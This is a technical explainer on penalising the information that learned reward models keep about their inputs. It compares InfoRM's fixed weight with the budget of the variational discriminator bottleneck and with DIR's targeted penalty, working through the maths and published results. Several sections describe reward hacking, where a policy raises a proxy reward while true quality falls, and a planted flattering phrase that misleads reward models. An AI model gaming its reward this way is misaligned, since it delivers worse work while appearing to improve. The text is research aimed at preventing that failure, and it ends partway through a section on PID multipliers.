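# Setting the strength of information penalties on learned rewards: fixed weights and information budgets

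## What is an information penalty on a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the program that chooses actions, to increase a numerical reward. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or running naturally, nobody can write a formula for that reward, so engineers train a neural network to supply it. This reward model learns to score responses or states from human preferences or demonstrations. An information penalty is an extra term in the reward model's training loss that grows with the amount of information the model keeps about its input. Engineers hope that a model restricted in this way will keep the features that predict human preference and drop the others. They have to set the strength of the penalty, either as a fixed weight or as a limit on the amount of information.

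Answer length is a familiar example of a feature that reward models overuse. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and then trained language models against them. On WebGPT, a collection of human judgements of long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length; the rest came from longer answers. WebGPT was the most extreme case. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, about half the gain remained, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit.

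The preference data explain surprisingly little of this. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the WebGPT labels on 55.7% of pairs, and with the labels of the most length-biased of the three datasets on 63.1%. In the training data of *RRM* (2024), a method for more robust reward models, the preferred response is the longer one around 60% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the learned reward correlated with length at 0.72. The reward model had turned a weak pattern into its main criterion. As Singhal and colleagues grant, length may be a legitimate sign of quality, since a longer answer can tell the reader more. They tried to correct the bias by balancing the data by length. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On another of the datasets, balancing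 barely changed the correlation.

### Two ways to learn a reward

The evidence on information penalties comes from two kinds of reward learning. In preference learning, an annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

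Here r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labelled pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero. The reward model then supplies the reward for training a language model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

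Adversarial learning from demonstrations needs no rankings. It starts from recordings of an expert, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), alternate two steps: the discriminator trains on fresh samples of both kinds, and the policy then takes a step towards behaviour that the discriminator classes as expert. The discriminator's output thus serves as the reward, and it changes for as long as the policy does. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and is useless as a reward for anything else, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), point out. AIRL therefore builds the discriminator around an explicit reward function:

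D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s is a state, a is an action, s′ is the next state, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly future reward loses value. The function g is the reward itself, and h captures the part of f that depends on how the environment moves from state to state. In deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant, and one can reuse g to train a new policy under changed conditions.

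A discriminator can also use too much of its input. It can tell the policy from the expert by any difference between them, including one that has no bearing on the skill. These differences can make the discriminator very accurate, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) puts an information budget on the discriminator to address this problem. If expert states and policy states do not overlap, a perfect classifier exists, and its output is flat nearly everywhere, so the policy can change its behaviour slightly in any direction without changing its reward.

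### From mutual information to a cost one can compute

To charge for information one must measure it. The standard measure is mutual information, which for an input X and an internal representation Z is

I(X;Z) = average of log [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

The mutual information between X and Z is zero when the two are independent, and it grows with how much Z narrows down X. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural. Peng and colleagues remark that telling two classes apart takes at least 1 bit, so a budget below 1 keeps a discriminator from separating expert and policy perfectly. But if the code uses natural logarithms, as deep-learning software normally does, a budget of 1 is 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, and the 1-bit threshold corresponds to a budget of about 0.69.

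The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed around 1999, asks for a representation that is informative about a label Y and otherwise as uninformative about the input as possible. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made it practical for neural networks. Their network has two parts. An encoder reads the input x and outputs a probability distribution p(z|x), and training draws a random vector z, the latent code, from that distribution. A decoder must then predict the label from z alone. The randomness does real work here, because a noiseless continuous code could carry an unlimited amount of information in its decimals. The objective is to maximise

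I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

where β is the penalty weight. In a reward model, Y is the annotator's choice or the expert-or-policy label.

Neither term is computable as it stands. The second one equals the average, over inputs, of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

I(Z;X) = average over x of KL[ p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ]

KL[p ‖ q] is the average under p of log(p/q), a measure of how far p departs from q. It is never negative. The obstacle is p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible inputs taken together, which would require an integral over every input. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), the prior. The exact effect of the replacement is

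average of KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ] = I(Z;X) + KL[ p(z) ‖ r(z) ]

Since the last term cannot be negative, the left-hand side is an upper bound on the mutual information. The reward model is penalised on this bound, which exceeds the mutual information by exactly the mismatch between the prior and the actual distribution of codes. Two models with the same value of the bound can therefore keep different amounts of information about their inputs.

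The label term gets a bound from the other side. For any decoder q(y|z), I(Z;Y) is at least the average of log q(y|z) plus the entropy of the labels, which is a constant that training can ignore. What remains is the ordinary prediction loss, and the quantity to minimise becomes

average of { −log q(y|z) + β KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ] }

Drawing a random z would normally block the gradients that train the encoder. To avoid this, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the program sets z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because the noise comes from outside the network, gradients can pass through μ and σ.

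With a Gaussian code of this kind and a standard normal prior, the cost has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ² )

The sum runs over the dimensions of the code. For a dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the term is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), about 0.82 nats or 1.18 bits. Of this, 0.5 nats come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 from narrowing the spread. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds nothing to the sum, and it carries no information about the input because its distribution never changes.

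Some compression can make a classifier more accurate. On ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, Alemi and colleagues reached 80.12% accuracy with β = 0.01, using about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, the same network used over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. (The large pretrained network that supplied the image features scored 80.4% by itself, so the bottleneck improved only on its own unpenalised version.) They also stress that the method finds the irrelevant parts of the input by itself, whereas some earlier work required the user to name them. This is much of the appeal for reward models, because a developer can name length and balance it by hand but may not notice other shortcuts.

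The training labels alone determine what counts as relevant under the penalty, so a bias in the labels is harder to remove than detail that does not help predict them. The penalty applies at the same rate to all information about the input, and a feature survives if it improves prediction by more than the penalty it adds. If the errors of the "longer wins" rule fall evenly on both sides, an accuracy of 55.7% means that the rule carries about 0.01 bits about the label, and 63.1% means about 0.05 bits. A strong penalty might well remove a feature that carries so little information about the label. But length also takes few bits to encode, and nothing in the objective guarantees that it is removed before a subtler feature that people care about.

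### A weight or a budget

Alemi and colleagues give the bottleneck in two forms, and both have found their way into reward learning. In terms of the computable cost they read:

| Fixed weight | Information budget |
|---|---|
| minimise prediction loss + β × information cost | minimise prediction loss, subject to information cost ≤ I_c |
| the user chooses β, a price per nat | the user chooses I_c, a number of nats |
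| the information cost follows from training | the price follows from training |

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the weighted form for language reward models. Peng and colleagues use the budget, with a multiplier that training adjusts to hold the information at I_c. The meaning of β differs between papers. Tishby and colleagues attached it to the label term, and Alemi and colleagues moved it to the input term, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes. A large β therefore means weak compression in the older convention but strong compression in the reward-model papers.

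RLHF commonly includes a second KL penalty, which subtracts λ KL[π ‖ π₀] from the reward while the policy trains. Here π₀ is the language model at the start of reinforcement learning. This policy KL penalty limits how far the model's outputs can drift from those of π₀, but it doesn't change the reward model or correct its faults. The information penalty acts earlier, on what the reward model learns.

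### Fidelity, stability and two ways to fail

Reward fidelity is how closely the learned reward agrees with the preferences it represents, including on inputs unlike the training data. Those inputs cause most of the difficulty, because a policy in training keeps producing responses that no annotator has ranked. A reward model can fit the labelled pairs through features such as length and then predict preferences poorly on other inputs. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) call this failure reward misgeneralisation in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which extends InfoRM. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset may not reveal it at all.

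A reward is good for policy stability if a policy trained on it improves steadily, without breaking down or exploiting the reward's errors. The flat discriminator described above is bad for stability even though it classifies perfectly.

The best-known instability is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Miao, Zhang and colleagues observed it in simulation, using a large "gold" reward model in place of a human to label the training data for a smaller proxy model. The policy trained only on the proxy's score. With a standard reward model as the proxy, both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Outside simulation there is no gold score, so the point where quality starts to fall is much harder to find.

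When the penalty is too strong, the latent code collapses and carries almost no information about the input. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got their best results using codes of 10 to 100 bits and β between 0.001 and 0.01. Just above 0.01, the error rate rose sharply as the code fell below the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. On that task, at least, the best range for β ended very close to the point of collapse. A code cannot contain more information about the label than about the input, so at β = 1 or above no code does better than an empty one. In a reward model, an empty code gives every response the same score, up to noise, so the policy has no reward signal to optimize.

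## How does a fixed weight work in reward models trained on human preferences?

InfoRM is the clearest case of a fixed information penalty in a preference-trained reward model. Miao and colleagues build it from a language model that already follows instructions, changing the last layer to output a latent code and adding a small network that turns the code into a score. The penalty weight, β, is set before training and stays constant throughout.

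### From a response to a penalised score

The language model is the encoder. It reads the prompt and one response as a single text and produces a hidden state, a long vector that represents the text. A linear layer maps this vector to the K means and K standard deviations of a Gaussian code. A small decoder network then maps a code of K numbers to one score. An ordinary reward model computes the score directly from the hidden state, so the linear layer and the decoder are the only additions. In the dialogue experiments, the encoder was Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with seven billion parameters. The default settings are K = 128 and β = 0.1.

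For each labelled pair, the program draws one code for the chosen response and one, with fresh noise, for the rejected response. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + β ( KL(chosen) + KL(rejected) )

where r is the decoder's output and each KL term compares that response's code distribution with a standard normal prior. The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss. The encoder treats the two responses separately, so the sum of the KL terms is the information cost of the whole pair, about twice the cost of one response. An implementation that averages the two terms needs twice the β for the same effect.

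Suppose the model scores the chosen response 0.8 points above the rejected one, and the information terms for their codes are 2 and 1.5 nats. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.371 and the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.35, for a total of 0.721. A model with an empty code would give both responses the same score, and its total loss would be ln 2, or 0.693. The first model's total loss on this pair is therefore slightly higher, even though it ranks the responses correctly.

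Miao and colleagues' pseudocode computes the code with the same function call when training the reward model and during reinforcement learning. If that call samples noise in both cases, the same response receives a different reward each time the policy produces it. A larger β makes this worse because it pushes the code's standard deviations towards 1 and its means towards 0.

### How much information a given β leaves

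A reward model with a lower training loss than the empty code must have a penalty below 0.693 per pair, which limits the information it can keep to less than 0.693/β nats per pair. At β = 0.1 the limit is 6.9 nats, or about 3.5 nats (5 bits) per response, and the model could approach it only by predicting every label with near certainty. InfoRM agrees with about 73% of held-out pairs on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. If its confidence is well calibrated, the limit drops to about 1.6 nats per response, which is very little for a code with 128 dimensions. At β = 0.0001, the 0.693/β limit is thousands of nats, so the penalty barely constrains the model.

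The code should be empty once β reaches 1. Real annotators disagree and make mistakes, so a nat of information in the code reduces the Bradley–Terry loss by less than one nat, and the code should become empty at a smaller β.

These ceilings follow directly from the published loss and do not depend on the size of the language model. They hold if training gets close to the minimum and the software computes the penalty as written in the formula.

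### Information conditional on the label

Miao and colleagues state their objective in a slightly different form from the loss they compute. Writing X for the input, Z for the code and Y for the label, the stated objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

The second term, I(X;Z|Y), is the information the code gives about the input once the label is known. This is an attractive definition of irrelevant information because it excludes whatever the code contains about the label itself. To make the loss computable, the method instead penalises a KL upper bound on I(X;Z), which is at least as large as I(X;Z|Y). The computed loss therefore penalises all the information the code keeps about the input, including the useful part.

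One can work out how much the substitution matters. The code depends only on the input, so the total information splits exactly into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

Solving for the conditional term and putting it into the stated objective gives

(1 + β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

and dividing by 1 + β turns this into the usual bottleneck objective with weight β/(1 + β). If one could optimise the conditional form exactly, a weight of 0.1 would therefore act like 0.091 in the computed form, which is hardly a difference. A weight of 1 would act like 0.5, and a weight of 2 like 0.67. However large β became, the equivalent weight would stay below 1, the point at which the computed form is certain to collapse. So for small β the two forms are interchangeable, while from about 0.5 upwards the computed loss is much harsher than the stated objective.

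### What happened when Miao and colleagues varied β

The 2024 paper includes a sensitivity study on Anthropic-Harmless, a dataset of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. For each setting, Miao and colleagues trained a policy with the resulting reward model, and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The win rate excludes ties, so 50% means no improvement.

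| β | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 70.4% |
| 0.1 | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% |
| 1 | 66.6% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% |
| 2 | 54.6% |

| Code dimension | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 60.8% |
| 32 | 66.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% |
| 128 | 75.8% |
| 256 | 72.9% |
| 512 | 64.8% |

They conclude that β = 0.1 and 128 dimensions work best. The 75.8% appears in both series, so they presumably varied one setting at a time and held the other at its best value. That would mean they tested eleven distinct combinations, which give no information about how β and the dimension interact.

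The sensitivity study's grid for β jumps from 0.0001 to 0.1, a factor of a thousand, so the optimum could lie anywhere in that gap or a little above 0.1. Miao and colleagues list 0.001 and 0.01 among the values from which they chose β for their experiments, but the sensitivity study has no win rate for either.

It is also unclear whether β = 0.1 is better than β = 0.5. Every experiment used the same random seed, and the paper has no error bars because repeated runs would have taken too much computing time. If GPT-4 picked a winner in 500 comparisons, chance in the choice of prompts would give each win rate a standard error of about 1.9 points, as large as the gap between the two settings. In the paper's main comparison on the same dataset, InfoRM wins 57.1% of the time against the starting model, loses 16.6% and ties the rest. Excluding ties, its win rate is 77.5%, compared with 75.8% in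 the sensitivity study. These two figures may come from different runs or training settings, but they differ by 1.7 points, almost as much as the win rates for β = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

The study supports a broad plateau followed by a decline. The win rate changes by 5.4 points between β = 0.0001 and β = 0.5, a 5,000-fold range, then falls by 19 points between 0.5 and 2. This is fairly good news for someone choosing β by trial, since a value that is far too small does little harm and only one that is much too large does serious damage. The plateau also limits how much of the improvement can be credited to the penalty, because the policy still improved a great deal on the starting model at β = 0.0001, where information is barely penalized.

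The results at the top of the range are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 1 the exact minimum of the loss is an empty code, so the reward would be pure noise and a policy trained on it should win about half the time. The actual policy won 66.6% of the time. The difference between β and β/(1 + β) cannot explain this, because the pseudocode adds β times the ordinary KL term. Training may have stopped well before the minimum, since it made only one pass over the data, and reinforcement learning can exploit even a faint signal if it persists across many samples. Alternatively, the software may average the KL over the 128 dimensions of the code, whereas the formula sums it. In that case a nominal β of 1 would be a penalty of about 0.008 per nat, and the recommended 0.1 would be about 0.0008. Anyone reusing the recommended value should check in the released software which quantity it multiplies.

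The code dimension also has a larger effect than the theory predicts. The win rate fell by 11 points between 128 and 512 dimensions, even though dimensions the encoder leaves unused add nothing to the KL penalty and should be harmless. Unused dimensions still feed random numbers into the decoder, and several hundred noisy inputs may be too many for it to learn to ignore in one pass through the data. If the software averages the KL over dimensions, the penalty would also weaken as the code grows. Either way, the dimension is a second setting to tune, and over the tested range it mattered about as much as β.

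### Can theory supply the weight?

Miao and colleagues support the penalty with a bound on the generalisation error, which is the gap between the reward model's average loss on new data and on its training data. In the bound, the gap shrinks as the number of training examples n grows and as the mutual information between input and code falls. This is a reason to penalise information, but it doesn't determine β, because the bound covers only the gap, and a code with less information also fits the preferences less well.

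The bound has other weaknesses. As printed, it contains the square root of the logarithm of the mutual information, which is undefined when the mutual information is below one nat. This logarithm appears to be a slip, because the next step of the inequality replaces the mutual information with the number of possible codes, and mutual information is at most the logarithm of that number. A Gaussian code has infinitely many possible values, so that step gives no finite limit. The bound also concerns new data from the same source as the training data, whereas reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy's responses away from that source. In practice, β is still chosen empirically.

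The 2025 extension by Miao and colleagues uses the same loss, with β again a free parameter, for reward models built on four language models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One weight might work for all four, because both parts of the loss are in nats, so β doesn't depend on the width of the hidden state or the scale of the scores. But a language model that represents the relevant features more cleanly can predict more of the label from each nat, so it will keep a different amount of information at the same β. The extension also introduces a second hand-set weight, for a penalty that uses the same latent codes and applies to the policy during reinforcement learning.

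The effect of a given β also depends on label quality. In some of their simulations, Miao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs. Random mislabelling at this rate halves the correlation between any feature and the label. The information a weak predictor carries about the label is roughly proportional to the square of that correlation, so it falls to about a quarter. For such a predictor, a β of 0.1 on the noisy labels is as severe as 0.4 on clean ones. This can be an advantage, because the model automatically keeps less information when its labels are less reliable, but a β tuned on carefully checked data may be too strong for a noisier dataset.

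### A weight on one named attribute

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply a fixed weight to a penalty on only the information that the reward model keeps about an attribute chosen in advance, such as length, rather than about the whole input. They object that a general penalty like InfoRM's cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because no term in its loss refers to that bias.

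The objection is sound, and a simple case strengthens it. Suppose the encoder puts a single number into the code, quality plus c times length, and that length is unrelated to quality but slightly predicts the labels. For small c, adding length improves the prediction in proportion to c, while the information penalty rises only in proportion to c², so including a little length always improves the overall objective. If the features are Gaussian, length keeps the same share of the score at every β, and a stronger penalty only adds noise to the whole score. A general penalty can then remove length only by removing everything. Real encoders may not find such an efficient code, and a feature that takes up its own dimensions is easier to remove. But the example gives reason to doubt that a large enough β will filter shortcuts from the preferences.

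The method of Li and colleagues, called DIR, maximises

I(Ŷ;X) − λ I(Ŷ;B)

where Ŷ is the preference that the model predicts, X is the prompt with its two responses, B is the unwanted attribute and λ is the fixed weight. The first term again leads to the Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, they use the fact that the model computes its prediction from the hidden states, so the prediction cannot contain more about B than the hidden states do. A small classifier tries to guess B from the difference between the hidden states of the two responses. For length, it has to guess only whether the chosen response is the longer one, which is far easier than guessing a number of tokens. The estimate of the information is then the average, over the pairs in a batch, of

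log q(bᵢ|hᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ|hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the difference in hidden states for pair i, bᵢ is that pair's attribute, and q is the classifier's probability. The estimate is high when the classifier finds the pair's own attribute more likely than the attributes of other pairs, and zero when the hidden states are no help. The reward model's loss adds λ times this estimate. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would encourage the information, though the text leaves no doubt about the intention.)

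Unlike InfoRM's KL term, this estimate depends on a second network, a classifier that must be updated as the reward model changes. If the classifier is poor, the fixed weight may multiply an estimate that is below the true information, and the penalty misses the information the classifier fails to detect. Li and colleagues therefore update the classifier within every batch, with a learning rate 500 times that of the reward model.

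Too large a λ can make the model lose the legitimate part of the preference that is correlated with B. For example, a model without information about which answer is longer will struggle to reward thoroughness. Too large a β can collapse the whole representation, but no value of λ forces this, because a hidden state can still be rich in information about everything except B. When Li and colleagues varied λ, they found a trade-off between learning the preferences and removing the bias.

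Their most useful test for comparing the two approaches involves a planted shortcut. They inserted the words "Yes, you are right." before some responses in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and varied both the share of affected pairs and how often the phrase went with the chosen response. They then measured accuracy on untouched test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. In the worst case, with 80% of pairs affected and the phrase on the chosen side 70% of the time, the results were:

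| Reward model | Untouched pairs | Phrase on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% |

The general penalty (InfoRM) recovered much of the loss without any information about the phrase, and the targeted penalty (DIR) recovered more. On the pairs with the added phrase, InfoRM beat the standard model in all nine combinations, and DIR beat InfoRM in eight. On the untouched pairs, InfoRM beat DIR in four of the nine. The general penalty seems to do better in practice than the Gaussian example suggests, although a targeted penalty has an obvious advantage when the test measures the feature it targets.

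A very small amount of bad data about formatting misled the standard reward model. Li and colleagues added false preferences for bold text to 0.7% of the training pairs and for lists to 1.4%. The standard model then preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, DIR's accuracy rose on three subsets and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth. The experiment did not include InfoRM as a baseline, though the comparison would have been useful because a bias that matters in so few pairs would be a hard test for a penalty on average information.

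The targeted penalty achieved less on length. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, another test set for reward models, fell from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest among the methods Li and colleagues compared, but most of the correlation remained. Some of what remained may be legitimate, and the classifier's simple longer-or-shorter target may miss part of the dependence on length.

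Li and colleagues also tried a cruder fixed weight, which subtracts 0.001 points from the reward for every token in the response. An extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1 points, enough to reduce a Bradley–Terry probability of 50% to 47.5%. After reinforcement learning with this penalty, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4%. It rose to 66.2% with DIR and stayed at 62.8% with InfoRM. One drawback of a per-token penalty, which β does not share, is that its strength depends on the scale of the reward scores. If one reward model spreads its scores twice as widely as another, the same 0.001 penalty is half as strong.

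### The case for leaving the weight alone

A fixed weight suits preference learning better than adversarial learning. The pairs and their labels stay the same throughout reward-model training, whereas a discriminator is trained against a policy that keeps changing. With the data and β both fixed, the loss function doesn't change either, so one can compare checkpoints on it, and a rise in the loss means something has gone wrong.

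Reward-model training is also short. In the simulations, Miao and colleagues trained for one pass over about 20,000 preference pairs in batches of 64, which is a little over 300 updates. A rule that adjusts the weight during training would have to find the right value within those updates, and it would add its own settings, such as a step size and a starting value. For InfoRM, the KL term has a closed form and needs no extra network, so the penalty adds one line to the loss.

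Finding β takes a lot of computation. Miao and colleagues chose from three values of β and three code dimensions, which make nine possible reward models. Judging each one by its effect on the policy requires a reinforcement learning run and a round of comparisons in which GPT-4 compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. In their simulations, they also tuned the policy KL penalty by hand, from eight candidates, for the methods that used it. If the best β depended on the weight of that penalty, a full search would need 72 runs, and more with repeated seeds. They propose indicators computed from the latent codes as a guide that takes less computation, but a developer who changes the language model or the dataset still has to train several reward models to learn which β to use.

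## How does an information budget with an adjusted multiplier work?

Peng and colleagues' variational discriminator bottleneck replaces the search for β with a budget I_c and a rule that raises or lowers β after every update.

### One training update

The discriminator passes each state through a Gaussian encoder like InfoRM's and then through a classifier, which is a single linear unit followed by the logistic function. The classifier's output D is close to 1 for codes typical of the expert and close to 0 for codes typical of the policy. The information cost is an average over equal numbers of expert and policy states. The Lagrangian adds the budget to the classification loss as an extra term:

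L = classification loss + β × (information cost − I_c), with β ≥ 0

Training changes the networks to lower L and changes β to raise it. The derivative of L with respect to β is simply the cost minus the budget, so a step uphill is

β ← max(0, β + α × (information cost − I_c))

where α is the step size. When the cost exceeds the budget, β rises and the following updates compress the code more. When the cost is below the budget, β falls, but never below zero. This is dual ascent, which Peng and colleagues call dual gradient descent.

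In the textbook version, the networks train to convergence for each value of β. Peng and colleagues instead alternate between one gradient step on the encoder and classifier and one update of β. The term β × I_c has no effect on the networks, so at each step they train on an ordinary weighted loss with the current β. The multiplier can stop changing when the measured information equals the budget, or when β is zero and the discriminator stays within the budget without a penalty.

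Without the constraint, the encoder can push the means so far apart that the noise in the code hardly matters. When Peng and colleagues trained a simulated character to imitate a dance, using a noisy code but no information penalty, the discriminator took longer to learn but still became almost perfectly accurate.

### Why the right weight changes during adversarial training

Half of a discriminator's training data comes from the policy, so the data changes whenever the policy does. Suppose a single yes-or-no feature separates expert states from policy states, and yes and no are equally common overall. Early in training, the feature matches the expert-or-policy label 95% of the time, a correlation of 0.9. In this simple case, the code keeps information about the feature only if β is below the square of the correlation, 0.81. Later, once the policy behaves more like the expert, the feature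 matches the label only 60% of the time, so the correlation falls to 0.2 and the limit on β to 0.04.

A fixed β of 0.1 would work at the start of this run, but it would remove all information from the code before the end, even though the policy could still learn something from the feature. A fixed β of 0.03 would leave some information in the code throughout but barely restrict the discriminator early on. A budget avoids both problems if the multiplier can fall fast enough as the policy improves.

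### How fast the multiplier moves

For motion imitation, Peng and colleagues used a budget I_c of 0.5 nats and a step size α of 0.00001. Suppose β starts at zero and the KL divergence stays at 20 nats. Each update adds 0.00001 × 19.5, or 0.000195, so β reaches 0.1 after about 510 updates. β falls much more slowly because the KL divergence cannot be negative. It can be at most 0.5 nats below the budget, so each update lowers β by at most 0.000005, and returning from 0.1 to zero takes at least 20,000 updates.

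The multiplier β is in effect a running total of past violations. It keeps growing until the amount of information in the code first drops to the budget, so it is highest just when the penalty should start to weaken. If β is then too high, the code may carry almost no information for thousands of updates, during which the policy gets little useful reward. In the example of the changing feature, β has to fall as the policy improves, but this rule is slow to lower it.

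A smaller budget makes the problem worse. Peng and colleagues used I_c = 0.05 for one maze task. At the same α, β would need at least 200,000 updates to undo a rise of 0.1. The maze runs had 200 rounds of policy training with 100 discriminator updates between rounds, or about 20,000 updates in all. If α was also 0.00001 there, β could have fallen by at most 0.01 over a whole run.

A steady cost of 20 nats is a pessimistic assumption, since the cost normally starts to fall as β rises. In the motion-imitation runs, the information cost settled at the budget. The small step size also limits the effect of noise on β. The cost is estimated from a random batch of states, and an error of one nat in a batch moves β by only 0.00001. But the small step size also makes dual ascent much better at following gradual changes in the data than sudden ones.

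### What a budget of half a nat allows

A budget has a meaning that a weight lacks, because one can convert it into a limit on the discriminator's accuracy before training starts. With equal numbers of expert and policy states, the label has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The code can remove at most I_c nats of that uncertainty, which leaves at least 0.693 − I_c. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to errors, then requires the error rate e to satisfy

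−e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) ≥ 0.693 − I_c

Solving this for the budgets that Peng and colleagues used gives the following minimum error rates. (They also applied the method to image generators, where the discriminator separates real images from generated ones.)

| Budget | Task | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | motion imitation, simpler maze | 5% |
| 0.2 nats | images of faces (CelebA) | 19% |
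| 0.1 nats | small photographs (CIFAR-10), high-resolution faces (CelebA-HQ) | 28% |
| 0.05 nats | harder maze | 34% |

For the maze rows, the table's limits apply only to what the classifier can learn from the code. Those runs used a bottlenecked version of AIRL, whose discriminator also receives the action probability π(a|s), which does not pass through the code, so the full discriminator could be more accurate.

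A Gaussian code cannot quite reach Fano's limit. Take a code with one useful dimension, where expert states have mean m, policy states have mean −m, and the spread is the same for both. The highest accuracy it can reach at an information cost of I nats is

Φ(√(e^(2I) − 1))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At 0.5 nats this is about 90%, compared with the 95% that Fano's inequality allows.

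On the dance task, the discriminator's accuracy settled at around 80%. By the same formula, a Gaussian code needs only 0.27 nats to reach this accuracy, roughly half the budget. The rest may have encoded differences between states of the same class, or come from the mismatch between the codes and the prior. The policy may also have become so similar to the expert that higher accuracy was impossible. The budget therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy, and the actual accuracy can be well below it.

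The conversion also works for preference pairs. InfoRM's 73% agreement with held-out pairs requires at least 0.11 nats per pair, or 0.055 nats per response. A useful reward model probably needs much more, because its score has to separate many degrees of quality.

### Where the budget does not bind

The limit on accuracy applies to codes with noise, but the policy never receives a reward from a noisy code. Its reward for a state s is

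r = −log(1 − D(μ(s)))

where μ(s) is the mean of the code. Peng and colleagues found that using the mean worked well enough for their tasks. It also means that a given state always receives the same reward until the discriminator changes.

Without the noise, however, the reward can separate expert from policy much better than one would expect from the budget. For example, the best Gaussian code at 0.5 nats has means of 0.80 and −0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.61. The classifier misclassifies about one in ten noisy codes but classifies every mean correctly. With the optimal classifier for this code, the reward is about 3.5 at the expert's mean and 0.03 at the policy's.

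The constraint still makes the reward smoother. The classifier has to learn from overlapping clouds of codes, so its output changes gradually between their means. The reward is therefore smoother over codes but not necessarily over states, because the budget does not stop the encoder from giving very different codes to two similar states. Peng and colleagues consider the budget complementary to a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its input, and combine the two in some experiments.

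They also prove that the gradients pulling an image generator's outputs towards real images cannot vanish if every input uses at most I_c of information. Each pull is proportional to the density of a real image's code distribution at the generated image's mean code, so it vanishes if the two images' mean codes are too far apart. With a budget of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, every mean is within 1 of the origin, so two means are at most 2 apart. The density is then at least e⁻², or 14%, of its peak.

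Training enforces the limit only on average, which is much weaker than enforcing it on every input. If one state in 40 uses 20 nats and the others use none, the average is exactly 0.5. The mean of that one state can then lie 6.3 units from all the others, where their density is about two billionths of its peak. The policy might well be doing something unusual in such a state and most need correction there. Peng and colleagues say one could enforce the limit on every input by updating β with the largest violation, but they found the average more convenient. The theorem also applies to policies only by analogy, since a policy receives rewards from the discriminator but no gradients through it.

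### Faster and steadier multipliers

Slow correction and oscillation are common problems when a multiplier enforces a constraint. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains them using control theory. Dual ascent is integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. The paper turns this into a PID controller by adding a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which responds when the error is growing.

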